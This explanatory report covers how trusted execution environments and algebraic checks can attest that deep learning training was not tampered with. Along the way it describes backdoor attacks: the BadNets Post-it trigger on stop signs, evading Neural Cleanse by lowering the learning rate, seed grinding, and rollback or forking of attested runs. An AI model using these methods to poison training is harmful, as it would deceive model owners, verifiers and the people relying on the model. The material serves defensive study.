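# Trusted execution environments and the integrity of deep learning training

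## Causative attacks and what a trusted execution environment offers against them

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory and execution the hardware isolates from the machine's operator. Cloud companies sell TEEs mainly as a way to protect data while software is processing it. In machine learning, the same hardware can also produce signed evidence that a training run used the claimed code, data and settings.

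Such evidence matters because a neural network's test results give little information about how it was trained. Someone who interferes with the training can produce a model that scores as well as an honestly trained one but misbehaves on inputs they choose.

### One training step

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeats a short cycle, called the training step, to search for weights that bring the function's outputs close to known answers.

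The program draws a small group of examples, the batch, at random from the dataset. It runs them through the network layer by layer (the forward pass), and a loss function turns the gap between the outputs and the right answers into a single number. In the backward pass the program works from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would grow if that weight grew. The update then moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction. Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020), in *GOAT*, a system for checking outsourced training, write the update in a form equivalent to this:

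W(t+1) = W(t) − α · ∇L(W(t))

W(t) stands for the weights at step t, ∇L for the gradient of the loss on that step's batch, and α for the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales each update. An epoch is one pass through the dataset, and a training run may need hundreds of them.

A model with a single weight can show how a causative attack works. Suppose the model predicts w times x, with w starting at 1, and is trained on an example where x is 2 and the right answer is 6. The prediction is 2. With squared error as the loss, the gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, and a learning rate of 0.05 moves the weight from 1 to 1.8, closer to the correct value of 3. If an attacker changes the recorded answer from 6 to −6, the gradient becomes 2 × (2 + 6) × 2 = 32, and the weight moves to −0.6 instead. An attacker who leaves the data alone and replaces the gradient of −16 with 32 gets the same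 weight.

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the final weights depend on every input to the run. These inputs are the code, the data, the order of the batches, the starting weights, the random seeds (the starting values of the generators behind shuffling and other random choices), and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, batch size and number of steps). Two runs that share all of these should finish with the same weights, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

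### Causative and exploratory attacks

The vocabulary for attacks on training predates deep learning. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks on learning systems, mainly spam filters and network intrusion detectors, along three axes. The first axis is the attacker's influence. A causative attack alters training by influencing the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the learner, or analyses it offline, to find out what it will let through. The second axis is whether the attacker targets particular inputs or any input. The third is whether the attacker aims to get something harmful past the system or to cause so many errors that its owners switch it off.

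Four years later the same group, in *The security of machine learning* (2010), counted eight classes of attack from these axes and illustrated them with a spam filter. In their causative example, a spammer sends harmless messages built from the same words as a sales pitch planned for later. The filter, which retrains on incoming mail and ignores word order, learns to treat those words as innocent. In the exploratory counterpart the spammer never touches the training and disguises the message itself until it passes. (Some texts write "causal attack" for the first kind; "causative" is the standard term.)

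In 2006 it made sense to define causative attacks by influence over the training data, because an organization trained its own filter on its own machines and an outsider could reach the filter only by feeding it examples. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pointed out in *BadNets* that this assumption suits models that are cheap to train, whereas deep networks are expensive enough that people often outsource the training. Whoever does the training can change the learning rate or batch size, add examples, or set the returned weights by hand. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, therefore distinguish between a dataset-level adversary, who can modify only the training set, and a training-level adversary, who can also modify the training process. To cover both, the definition of a causative attack has to include any attack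 that changes what a model learns by interfering with its training.

Current standards documents more often call these attacks "poisoning". The US standards institute, NIST (2025), divides attacks into training-time and deployment-time attacks and classifies the training-time attacks as poisoning, with data poisoning and model poisoning as the main types. It includes the source code of the learning algorithm, along with its random number generator and third-party libraries, among the things an attacker might control.

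| Point of entry | What the attacker does there |
|---|---|
| Data | Adds, alters or removes examples, or changes their labels |
| Code | Changes the training program, a library or a setting |
| Randomness | Picks the seeds or the batch order instead of leaving them to chance |
| Gradients | Returns false numbers in place of the computed ones |
| Saved checkpoints | Edits a stored copy of the half-trained weights before the run resumes |
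| Aggregation | In joint training, drops or reweights some participants' contributions |
| Final file | Edits or swaps the weights after the last step |

Protecting one of these points of attack does little if the others remain exposed. An attacker who cannot reach the data can forge gradients, with the same effect as in the one-weight example, or wait for the run to finish and edit the file. Even control of the batch order may be enough. Jia and colleagues cite earlier work in which, in the extreme case, an attacker planted hidden behaviour only by re-ordering the training examples. Checking that every example was present and unaltered would not have detected this.

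### A backdoor that testing misses

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret signal, the trigger. Gu and colleagues gave a simple example that much of the later literature builds on. They trained a detector on 8,612 images of US traffic signs, then retrained it with extra images in which some signs had a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, at the bottom. They labelled the stop signs that had the square as speed-limit signs.

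The tampered detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 90.0% for the untampered one. It classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. The team then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The average hides a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%. A customer who checked each class separately might have wondered why, though a gap like that can also have innocent explanations. The same paper's experiment on handwritten digits leaves no such clue, because the backdoored network made slightly fewer errors on clean images than the honestly trained one (0.48% against 0.50%). It still gave the attacker's chosen answer on more than 99% of images with the trigger.

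Testing fails here because the customer accepts the model if its accuracy on a held-out set reaches some target, but that set contains no triggers, and only the attacker knows what the trigger looks like. Further training does not reliably remove the problem either. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a tampered US detector on clean Swedish signs, the new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish images, better than its untampered counterpart, but 61.6% when the trigger was present.

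Several methods inspect the finished weights instead. Neural Cleanse, one of the most studied, finds the smallest change to an image that would make the model assign it to each class, and flags a class if its change is suspiciously small. Jia and colleagues found that a trainer could evade it just by lowering the learning rate while training on the tampered images. Trainers can also use subtler triggers than a yellow square. The Wasserstein attack generates them with a second network, which is trained to make the model's internal representations of tampered images resemble those of clean ones. This requires access to the model during training. These results don't prove that inspection can never work, but they are a reason to seek evidence about the process that produced the weights.

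### Hashes, signatures, measurements and attestation

TEEs supply that evidence with two standard cryptographic tools, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string. With a digital signature, the holder of a secret key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the message was signed with that secret key and has not been altered since.

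When a TEE starts, the hardware hashes the code and configuration loaded into it to produce a measurement. Remote attestation lets a distant party verify that measurement. The processor puts the measurement in a report and signs the report with an attestation key, a secret key that the chip maker has certified. The verifier, who may be a customer, an auditor or a regulator, follows the certificates back to the chip maker and compares the measurement with the one the agreed software should produce. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, in which a small separate processor on the same chip signs the report with a key derived from fuses set in the factory.

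A match shows the verifier which program started, but not whether that program is sound. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", because a TEE that loads sabotaged software will still produce a valid report of that software's measurement. The verifier therefore needs an independent reason to trust the code behind the expected hash, such as having written or reviewed it. The measurement also dates from the start of the run, so linking it to the data and the final weights requires further mechanisms.

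(The word "attestation" has a looser meaning in corporate governance. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* extends it to assurances about a model's performance or fairness, and to documents for annual reviews and regulatory filings. Remote attestation is much narrower than that.)

TEEs come in two sizes. The smaller is an enclave, as in Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects a single process. The operating system stays outside the enclave and is not trusted, and execution can enter the enclave only at points the developer fixed in advance. This keeps the trusted computing base small, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the evidence to be trustworthy. Enclaves can also have little memory. On the machine that Asvadishirehjini and colleagues used, an enclave had about 92 MB of protected memory. Larger programs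 had to keep moving encrypted pages in and out, and throughput fell considerably for some network designs.

A confidential virtual machine, as in AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX, protects an entire virtual computer, including its operating system, from the hypervisor, the software with which a cloud operator runs many customers' virtual machines on one physical computer. Ordinarily the hypervisor can read and change everything in a customer's machine. Under SEV-SNP, the chip encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and it detects attempts to substitute pages, replay old ones or remap addresses. Training software can run in such a machine without being redesigned for enclaves. However, the trusted computing base then includes a whole operating system, and a flaw in its kernel is as exploitable as it would be on any other computer.

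On its own, neither kind of CPU-based TEE protects the graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the arithmetic in deep learning. Much of the engineering in this field addresses this, either by checking the GPU's results from inside a TEE or by extending the protection to the GPU.

### Integrity without secrecy

Asad and colleagues separate the promises that a TEE makes. Confidentiality means that the operator cannot read what is inside. Integrity means that the operator cannot change it unnoticed. Attestation lets an outsider confirm what started. Availability is missing from the list, since whoever controls the power switch can always stop the machine, so a hostile operator can ruin a training run, but not secretly. (Integrity in this sense is a property of a computation. Barreno and colleagues used the same word for something else, namely keeping hostile inputs from getting past a classifier.)

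A trusted execution environment can show whether a model was trained honestly through its integrity and attestation guarantees. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign model trained on public photographs. The data doesn't need to be kept secret, but everyone who will share a road with a car using the model has an interest in training that is free of tampering. Their system therefore gives the GPU the training set unencrypted and focuses on detecting incorrect results.

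*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) takes the separation further and proposes "exclaves", execution environments that protect integrity and hold no secrets in software. It does so because existing TEEs rely on secrecy even when the user wants only integrity. In SGX, the attestation key sits in the memory of a special enclave. An attacker who extracts it through a side channel, by inferring it from traces such as timing or memory access patterns, can sign reports for runs that never happened. Exclaves leave the key entirely to hardware that software cannot read, though the user still depends on the key staying secret.

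*ExclaveFL* (2024), an earlier version of the work by the same team, calls confidentiality unnecessary for joint training. That is true of the training data, since each participant keeps its own data on its own machine and doesn't need to hide it from itself. It is less obviously true of the model. The team's survey of earlier systems includes one that uses TEEs to stop participants from looking at the model, because a model in training can reveal information about other people's data. Both the need for secrecy and the identity of the attacker depend on who is taking part.

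### Who the attacker is

A customer who rents a cloud for training chooses the network design, the dataset, the hyperparameters and perhaps the starting weights, and gets back a file of trained weights. The attacker is the cloud operator, a dishonest employee of the operator, or an intruder who has taken over its machines. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the network and the algorithm, and controls all the software on the host, the ordinary memory and the GPU, but cannot reach inside the CPU package. The attacker can therefore insert or delete inputs and return false gradients. This is the easiest of the situations for attestation because the customer is both the victim and the verifier, and knows which code and data to expect. The protection assumes that the customer's own data was clean to begin with, since a TEE will also run the training correctly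 on data that somebody poisoned earlier.

**Several parties train a model together.** They usually do this through federated learning, in which each data provider trains on its own data and sends an updated model or gradients to a central model provider, who combines the contributions and returns the result for another round. Banks might build a fraud detector this way without sharing their transactions with one another. Any participant may be the attacker. In *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022) say such attacks are hard to prevent because the model provider can neither control nor verify the participants' local training, while a single bad update can make the shared model useless.

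A participant can deviate without intending sabotage. Guo and colleagues mention a data provider who promises to train on a hospital's full patient records but uses only part of them to save money, and another who misconfigures a step that should have removed personal information. The model provider could also favour some contributions when it combines them, so data providers and the model provider each need to verify the other's work. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) covers one direction, the server's verification of participants. A recorder inside a TEE on each participant's device signs a report on the local training, and the server accepts only updates whose reports pass verification.

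Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give the authorities information about their training on request, including where the data came from and how they selected and filtered it. Developers already publish such claims. For example, the documentation of OpenAI's GPT-5 describes filtering the training data to reduce personal information. Guo and colleagues observe that these claims rest on reputation alone. An outsider with the code and the data could in principle repeat the training, but this would be very expensive, and even an honest repetition may give different weights because of rounding and other sources of randomness.

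In this situation, the developer is the suspect, rather than someone who tampered with the run against the developer's wishes. The developer may have trained on one dataset and reported another, or skipped a filter that it says it applied. The regulator had no part in the run and did not write the code, so it needs evidence that an outsider can check afterwards and a way to judge whether the measured program does what the developer says.

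It also faces an attacker with physical access to the hardware, which the others may lack. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP's threat model treats the cloud company, as operator of the hypervisor, as untrusted, but assumes that whoever houses the machine will not attack the chip physically, for example by tapping the connection between processor and memory. A customer who rents from a large cloud may find that assumption reasonable. A developer that trains in its own data centre has physical access and a motive to lie about the run, so a regulator who accepts its reports is trusting it not to tamper with the hardware.

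## How an attested training run works, step by step

The simplest attested run keeps all of the training inside one TEE and uses no GPU. Suppose a customer rents a confidential virtual machine from a cloud operator they do not trust. The customer wants the run to produce a trained model and a training certificate, which is a signed statement that ties the model's hash to the code, data and settings of the run. The launch steps below follow Asad and colleagues' description of AMD SEV-SNP. Other TEEs differ mostly in names and firmware details.

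### Building and launching the program

The customer packs the training program and an operating system into a machine image, and publishes the source code with build instructions. A verifier who repeats the build must get a byte-for-byte identical image, because otherwise there is no expected measurement to compare with. Asad and colleagues name three causes of mismatches: a compiler whose output varies, an unpinned library version, and a timestamp written into a file, which changes the hash without affecting the program's behaviour.

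When the operator starts the machine, the security processor on the chip computes the measurement one memory page at a time. For each page, it hashes together the current measurement, a hash of the page's contents, and the page's address, type and access permissions. The result becomes the new measurement, so the final value depends on every measured byte, each page's address and the order in which the pages were loaded.

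The launch measurement covers the firmware, the Linux kernel and its command line, a small start-up file system and the processor's initial state. It leaves out anything the machine loads later, which often includes the training program and its libraries. To cover those too, the builder can put a hash of the program disk into the measured part. The kernel then checks every block it reads from that disk against the hash.

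A customer who relies on the report alone learns of a wrong image only after it has started. SEV-SNP also lets the customer sign the expected measurement beforehand, so that the security processor stops the launch if the actual measurement differs.

### The challenge and the certificate chain

Before sending any data, the customer sends the machine a nonce, a random number used only once. The program inside the TEE asks the security processor for a report and fills the 64 bytes it may add with a hash of the nonce and of the public key for its encrypted connection to the customer. The nonce shows that the report isn't a copy from an earlier, honest launch. The public key protects the data if an operator passes the nonce to a genuine TEE but sends the customer's data to an ordinary machine, because that machine could not decrypt the data.

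The report is about a kilobyte long, and a chain of keys links its signature to AMD. AMD uses its root key to sign an intermediate key for each processor family, and uses the intermediate key to certify each chip's attestation key. The attestation key depends on the chip's firmware versions as well as its factory-set fuses, so updating the firmware changes the key, and a verifier can refuse reports from firmware with known flaws.

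The customer checks each signature in turn, starting from a stored copy of AMD's root certificate, because a root downloaded for each check could be forged, along with a chain of certificates below it that would pass the signature checks. The customer also checks AMD's list of revoked certificates.

Valid signatures show only that a genuine AMD chip made the report. The customer still has to compare the measurement with the expected one, confirm that debugging mode is off, check the firmware version against a minimum, and recompute the hash of the nonce and the connection key. If everything matches, the customer sends the data and any secret keys.

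### Committing to the data

The launch measurement identifies a program, but that program could run on any data. The customer therefore needs a commitment to the dataset, a short hash that fixes its contents. Hashing the whole file at the start works if the dataset then stays in protected memory. A large dataset stays on the operator's disk instead, so the operator could supply the right file for hashing, then change it before the program reads it for training. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

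A Merkle tree prevents this by letting the program check each block of the dataset separately. The data owner splits the dataset into blocks and hashes each one. They then hash the hashes in pairs, and repeat until one value remains, the root. Whenever the program reads a block, the host also supplies the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The program recomputes the root from the block and these hashes, and stops if the result differs from the committed root. For a dataset of about a million blocks, each check needs only 20 neighbouring hashes.

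Guo and colleagues use dm-verity, a standard Linux tool that makes these checks as the program reads the disk. They combine the root with a random value, called a salt, to form the commitment. Without the salt, someone who suspected what a small dataset contained could hash their guess and compare the result with the commitment.

### Settings, checkpoints and the final signature

The settings go into a file with its own hash. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a proposal for signed claims about language models, this file contains the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), learning rates, batch size, random seeds, code and library versions, data sampling method, and accelerator type and driver.

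Seeds need as much care as data because they fix the batch order, and an attacker can do damage through the order alone. A trainer who chooses the seed can try thousands in private and run the attested training with the most harmful one. The certificate would be accurate even though the model was compromised. One remedy is to compute the seed from the dataset's root and a random number that the verifier reveals only after receiving the root.

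Training then proceeds as usual, except that the program has to protect its checkpoints. A crash erases the protected memory, so the checkpoints must go to the operator's disk. Each checkpoint holds the weights, the position in the dataset, the step number, and the states of the optimizer and the random number generator. The program adds an authentication tag, computed from the file with a secret key that the customer sent over the encrypted connection. After a crash, the customer attests the new machine and sends the key again. The program recomputes the tag and rejects any checkpoint that someone has edited.

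After the last step, the program hashes the final weights and writes the training certificate. The certificate is too long for the report's 64-byte data field, so the program requests a new report with the certificate's hash in that field. The chip's signature then covers the certificate as well.

### What the training certificate asserts

The hardware signature covers only the measurement of the software at launch and 64 bytes that this software supplied. Any other conclusion about the run depends on the published code. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) explain in their paper on *Laminator*, a system for attesting facts about models, that if a program requests signatures only for computations it has carried out, a verifier who knows its code can conclude from a signature that the computation took place.

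Given that condition, the training certificate asserts that:

- software with this measurement ran in a TEE on a genuine chip;
- it started from weights with this hash;
- it trained on the data with this root, under the settings with this hash;
- it finished with weights that have this hash.

Attestation doesn't show whether the data were sound or the method sensible. Li (2025) makes the same distinction for research code in *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*, which proposes that authors run their analysis in an Intel TDX machine and send the proof to the journal. In a trial on published papers, this cost an average of $1.35 to $1.80 per paper. The proof shows that the submitted code produced the results, but not that the code implements the method described in the paper.

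The customer in this example sends the nonce at the start, but a regulator who examines the model two years later has no part in the run. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these two roles. An initiator requests the run and supplies the challenge, and verifiers check the evidence later without contacting the machine. Freshness matters a great deal to someone about to send secret data to a machine, but less to a later verifier, because a statement about a finished run does not go out of date.

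### A run with four data blocks

Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a toy hash of two numbers a and b, which is the last two digits of 17a + 29b + 3. It has only 100 possible values, so anyone could find two inputs with the same hash. SHA-256, a common real hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

The dataset has four blocks, each holding one input and its right answer: (2, 6), (1, 3), (3, 9) and (1, 4). The blocks' toy hashes are 11, 07, 15 and 36. Hashing 11 with 07 gives 93, hashing 15 with 36 gives 02, and hashing 93 with 02 gives the root, 42.

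The run trains the one-weight model from the previous section, with a starting weight of 1 and a learning rate of 0.05. Suppose the seed is 7 and puts the blocks in the order listed. The weight moves to 1.8 and then to 1.92, and the program saves a checkpoint. The weight then moves to 2.892 and to 3.0028, and the program saves another checkpoint and exports the final weight.

The hash of a weight uses the digits before and after the decimal point as the pair, so 1 hashes to 20, 1.92 to 88 and 3.0028 to 66. The hash of the settings uses the learning rate in hundredths and the seed, so 5 and 7 hash to 91. In this example, the program's measurement is 37.

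| Field | Value | What the verifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the program | 37 | The result of the verifier's own build |
| Starting weight | 20 | The hash of the agreed starting weight |
| Dataset root | 42 | The root that the data owner computed |
| Settings | 91 | The hash of the agreed settings file |
| Checkpoints | 88 after step 2, 66 after step 4 | The checkpoint records from the run |
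| Final weight | 66 | The hash of the model file received |

The verifier also checks the signature chain, as it does at launch, and confirms that the hash of the whole certificate equals the value in the signed report.

Suppose the operator changes the answer in block 3 from 9 to 2 on the disk. The program reads the block and computes a hash of 12, where the original block gives 15. Combined with the neighbouring hashes 36 and 93, this gives a root of 63 instead of 42, so the program halts without issuing a certificate. The operator could instead supply the altered dataset and its matching root from the start. The run would then finish with 63 in the certificate, and the verifier would reject the certificate because the data owner's root is 42.

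If an operator raises the learning rate to 0.5 in the settings file, the file's hash changes from 91 to 56 and the settings comparison fails. Writing the new rate into the program while still reporting 91 also fails, because the altered program's measurement is no longer 37.

Finally, suppose the operator replaces the model file after an honest run with one whose weight is 2.5. The certificate and its signatures remain valid, but the new file hashes to 82 and the certificate contains 66. If the operator changed the 66 to 82, the certificate's own hash would change and no longer match the one the chip signed.

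### Launch reports and runtime records

Every tampered run above, except the one with the rewritten program, starts with the same measurement as the honest run, because the chip measures the machine's memory only once, before the program opens a data file. Guo and colleagues raise this as one of their main objections to earlier systems for joint training. Participants in those systems check one another's launch reports, for example when they connect, but nothing links the reports to the final model.

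To fill the gap, the program creates a runtime record each time it completes a stage of work. It hashes the inputs and outputs and has the chip sign the hashes along with the program's measurement. In the example, one record would list 20, 42 and 91 as inputs and 88 as the output. The next would list 88, 42 and 91 as inputs and 66 as the output. If the operator had edited the checkpoint between the stages, the later record's input would not match the earlier record's output, which would reveal the edit even if the checkpoints had no authentication tags.

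Signing is fast enough to do often. In tests by Duddu and colleagues on Intel SGX, a hardware signature took roughly 15 to 32 milliseconds. They also created a signing key inside the enclave, had the hardware attest to its public half once, and signed later results in software, which took less than 5 milliseconds per signature. But the faster method keeps a key in the enclave's memory, and Guo and colleagues designed exclaves to avoid that exposure.

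Runtime records are only as reliable as the program that writes them. An attacker who breaks in after launch, such as through a kernel flaw, can have the chip sign false hashes, and the report will still show the correct launch measurement. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which produces signed training records without a TEE, allows no remote logins and runs only a fixed workflow, because anyone able to run their own code during training could falsify the record. Without a TEE, users of the record also have to trust the platform's operator, and the system's designers suggest adding a TEE later. The same restrictions on logins and code make sense inside a TEE.

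### Rollback and forking

Authentication tags and linked records reveal a forged checkpoint, but not a genuine one that is out of date. In a rollback attack, the operator stops the machine and restarts the run from an older checkpoint whose tag is still valid. SEV-SNP's protection against replayed memory pages does not extend to the disk. In a forking attack, the operator starts several copies of the machine from the same checkpoint and runs them separately.

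Restarting a fully deterministic run wastes time but produces the same weights. A restart is dangerous when something can vary afterwards. For example, in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018) apply random rotations and distortions to training images using the chip's random number generator, which gives new values each time.

Suppose the program in the four-block example draws a new order for the remaining blocks after every restart. From the checkpoint at 1.92, training on block 3 before block 4 gives a final weight of 3.0028, and training on block 4 first gives 2.9128. The operator can run both and deliver whichever they prefer. Each comes with a valid certificate containing the same measurement, root, settings and first checkpoint. Choosing among honest continuations gives an operator much less control than forging gradients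 would, but it gives them more control as the number of attempts grows.

Rollback can also undo a correction. If the customer removes a poisoned block of data partway through training, the operator can restore a checkpoint from before the removal, which contains the old data commitment.

Even a complete and consistent set of records does not rule out that the operator ran other executions and withheld their records. Guo and colleagues define each of their records as proof of "at least one execution" with the given inputs and outputs.

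The program can detect a rollback with a monotonic counter, a number that software can raise but never lower, kept in hardware or in a service that the operator cannot reset. The program raises the counter at every checkpoint and stores the new value in the checkpoint file. If the counter is at 2 on restart and the checkpoint contains 1, the checkpoint is old. A shared counter also stops forks, because the first copy to save raises the counter and the values in the other copies no longer match it. This check does not detect copies on separate machines with separate counters.

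An external log covers that case too. The program sends the hash of each checkpoint to a list that anyone can read and nobody can edit, and waits for confirmation before it continues. Two entries that both name 88 as their predecessor show that someone restarted or copied the run from that point. Chantasantitam and colleagues mention such a list, called a transparency log, as one way to pass attestations to verifiers. *Training Witnesses* (2026) sends its evidence about the training steps straight to the verifier because the files are large. A verifier who receives evidence during the run should also be able to notice a repeated step.

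Long runs crash for ordinary reasons, so an honest operator's log will also contain restarts, and the verifier needs a rule for how many to accept. Requiring the program to resume with its saved random state removes most of what an operator could gain by restarting.

### Systems that issue statements about training

Earlier systems put training into enclaves mainly to keep data and models secret. In *Chiron* (2018), a service provider runs its own training code on a user's data in a sandbox inside SGX enclaves. The provider cannot see the model, which leaves the enclave encrypted with a key that only the user knows. For larger jobs, several enclaves train on separate parts of the data and another enclave coordinates them.

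CalTrain, from the same year, trains one model on the encrypted data of several contributors. Each contributor attests the enclave before sending a decryption key, and the enclave discards data that fail authentication. CalTrain also stores a fingerprint of every training example with its contributor's identity. In a test, Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues used the fingerprints to trace a backdoor to the poisoned examples and the contributors who supplied them.

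However, the design could not have supported a training certificate for the whole model. It ran only the early layers of the network inside the enclave to save time, so an operator could have tampered with the rest. Because of Intel's licensing rules, the prototype also skipped remote attestation and assumed that it had succeeded.

Laminator, presented at a 2025 conference, is much closer to the protocol above. Its training enclave runs ordinary Python code and issues a "proof of training", which binds the model's hash to the architecture, dataset and training configuration. The enclave hashes each input file while copying it into protected memory, so the operator cannot change the file between hashing and copying. The verifier holds a list of trusted enclave measurements and the kinds of statement each enclave may make. Without this list, a dishonest developer could write an enclave that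 signs any claim and present its genuine signature to the verifier.

Statements from different enclaves can also support one another. One enclave may attest to the proportion of women in a dataset, another to a model's training on that dataset, and a third to the trained model's accuracy. The statements identify the dataset and the model by their hashes.

Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the training time, and 0.01% or less on the larger tasks. These figures are relative to the same training inside SGX without hashing and signing, so they exclude the slowdown from using an enclave and from not having a GPU. A text classifier with about two million weights took 3,564 minutes, almost two and a half days, to train on 37,500 film reviews.

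Chantasantitam and colleagues used Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with its own TEE, to extend the approach to language models. Under TDX, the processor authenticates a report with a key that software cannot access. A separate Intel enclave then checks the report and adds a signature that outsiders can verify.

Datasets for language models often don't fit in protected memory, and training programs usually read them in random order. PAL*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and multiplies the hashes together. For a dataset of n records, each read once, the result is:

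MSH = h(r₁|1) × h(r₂|2) × … × h(rₙ|n) mod q

Here h(rᵢ|i) is the hash of record i joined to its position number, and q is a large prime. The product is the same whatever order the program reads the records in, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, but a record read twice contributes its hash twice. The position number exposes substitutions. If the host supplies record 5 when the program requests record 2, the product contains the hash of record 5 joined to position 2, and the final value is wrong.

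With this method, a verifier detects a false block only when comparing the final value with the expected one, whereas a Merkle tree exposes it at once. The final value also doesn't record the reading order, so the verifier has to infer it from the code and the seed.

Training GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on a large collection of books took 425 minutes with these checks and 401 without them. When the team loaded the whole dataset into protected memory and hashed it once, the extra time fell to about three seconds. They also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, and found that it met their security goals under assumptions that exclude side channels and physical attacks. They leave training across many machines to future work, a serious gap because developers train their largest models that way.

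The system also needs a GPU with its own TEE. For older GPUs, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps the random numbers, optimizer and model state inside a CPU-based TEE and sends the heavy gradient computation to an untrusted GPU. The TEE then has to check the GPU's results.

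## Algebraic checks on the arithmetic of an untrusted GPU

A TEE on the processor can run a whole training program, but slowly. In *DarKnight*, Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram (2021) found that an ordinary GPU trained VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, about 120 times as fast as an Intel SGX enclave. Confidential virtual machines have removed most of the enclave's memory limit, but the gap in arithmetic speed remains. In *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give speeds of about 1.2 trillion operations per second for a modern server processor and more than 145 trillion for a data-centre GPU.

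The split design gives the heavy arithmetic to the GPU and has the TEE check the results. This only helps if checking a result takes the TEE much less work than computing it. Most calculations have no such shortcut, but matrix multiplication does, and it makes up most of the workload. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), the circuits that GPUs reserve for matrix multiplication do over 90% of the computing in frontier AI workloads.

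A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. In a simple layer of a neural network, a matrix X holds the batch, with one row per example, and a matrix W holds the weights. The GPU computes the entry in row i and column j of the product XW by multiplying row i of X by column j of W, number by number, and adding up the results. The layer then applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. There is no shortcut for checking this function comparable to the one for matrix products, so the TEE usually computes it itself.

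### Freivalds' check

Suppose the TEE sends two n-by-n matrices A and B to the GPU and receives a matrix C in return. Computing AB again by the standard method would take n³ multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheaper test in 1977. The TEE draws a random vector r, a column of n numbers, and compares two results:

A(Br) = Cr

If C is the true product, the two sides agree for every r, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. The TEE computes three matrix-vector products, each of which takes n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, the check needs 3 million multiplications instead of a billion.

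To see why a wrong C rarely passes, let D be the difference C − AB. The check passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. Since C is wrong, D has at least one entry d, in some row i and column j, that isn't zero. Entry i of Dr is then d × rⱼ plus terms that don't involve rⱼ. Whatever those other terms add up to, only one value of rⱼ brings the total to zero. If the TEE draws each number in r at random from a finite set S, it hits that value with a probability of at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the size of the set. After k independent repetitions, which cost 3kn² multiplications, the bound is:

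Pr[C passes every check, given C ≠ AB] ≤ 1/|S|ᵏ

For a 2-by-2 example, let A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], with a semicolon between the rows. The true product is [19 22; 43 50], but the GPU returns C = [19 22; 43 53]. The TEE draws r = (1, 2) and computes Br = (17, 23), then A(Br) = (63, 143). It also computes Cr = (63, 149) and rejects the result because the two vectors differ.

With r = (1, 0), the TEE would have missed the forgery, because the forged column would have been multiplied by zero. If the TEE draws each entry of r at random from the digits 0 to 9, this happens one time in ten. Ten independent repetitions reduce the chance of missing the forgery to one in ten billion.

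The bound holds only if C is fixed before the TEE draws r. An operator who knew r would be (1, 2) could return [19 22; 45 49], which has two wrong entries and still gives (63, 143). *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), a design for computing on secret data, therefore fixes the GPU's claimed result before it draws the secret vectors.

Whoever runs the check also needs the matrices themselves. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a system for auditing language models, points out that a commitment alone doesn't let an auditor do the multiplication. A regulator who holds only the hashes in a training certificate can't run Freivalds' check afterwards and has to trust that the attested program ran it.

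### Exact arithmetic and floating point

The argument that only one value of rⱼ gives zero depends on exact division by d. This is possible in a field, a number system in which one can divide by anything except zero. The integers modulo a prime p form a finite field, in which a computer keeps only the remainder after dividing each result by p.

The modulus has to be prime. Modulo 10, for example, an error of d = 5 disappears whenever rⱼ is even, so the check could miss it half the time rather than one time in ten.

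GPUs normally train networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. For example, on a machine that keeps three digits, with the single numbers A = 1.23, B = 4.56 and r = 7 in place of matrices, the TEE computes Br as 31.9 and A(Br) as 39.2. An honest GPU computes C = AB as 5.61, but the TEE then gets Cr = 39.3, which doesn't match A(Br).

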